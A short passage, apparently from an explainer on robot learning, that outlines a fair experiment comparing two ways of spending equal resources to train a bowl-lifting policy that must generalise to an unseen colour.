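In the black bowl example, a fair test would give two groups the same real arm, the same hours of a teacher's time and the same number of trial runs. One group would use these resources to mark what matters or run experiments, and the other would record bowls in as many colours as possible. Each group's policy would then have to lift a bowl in a colour that neither policy had seen.
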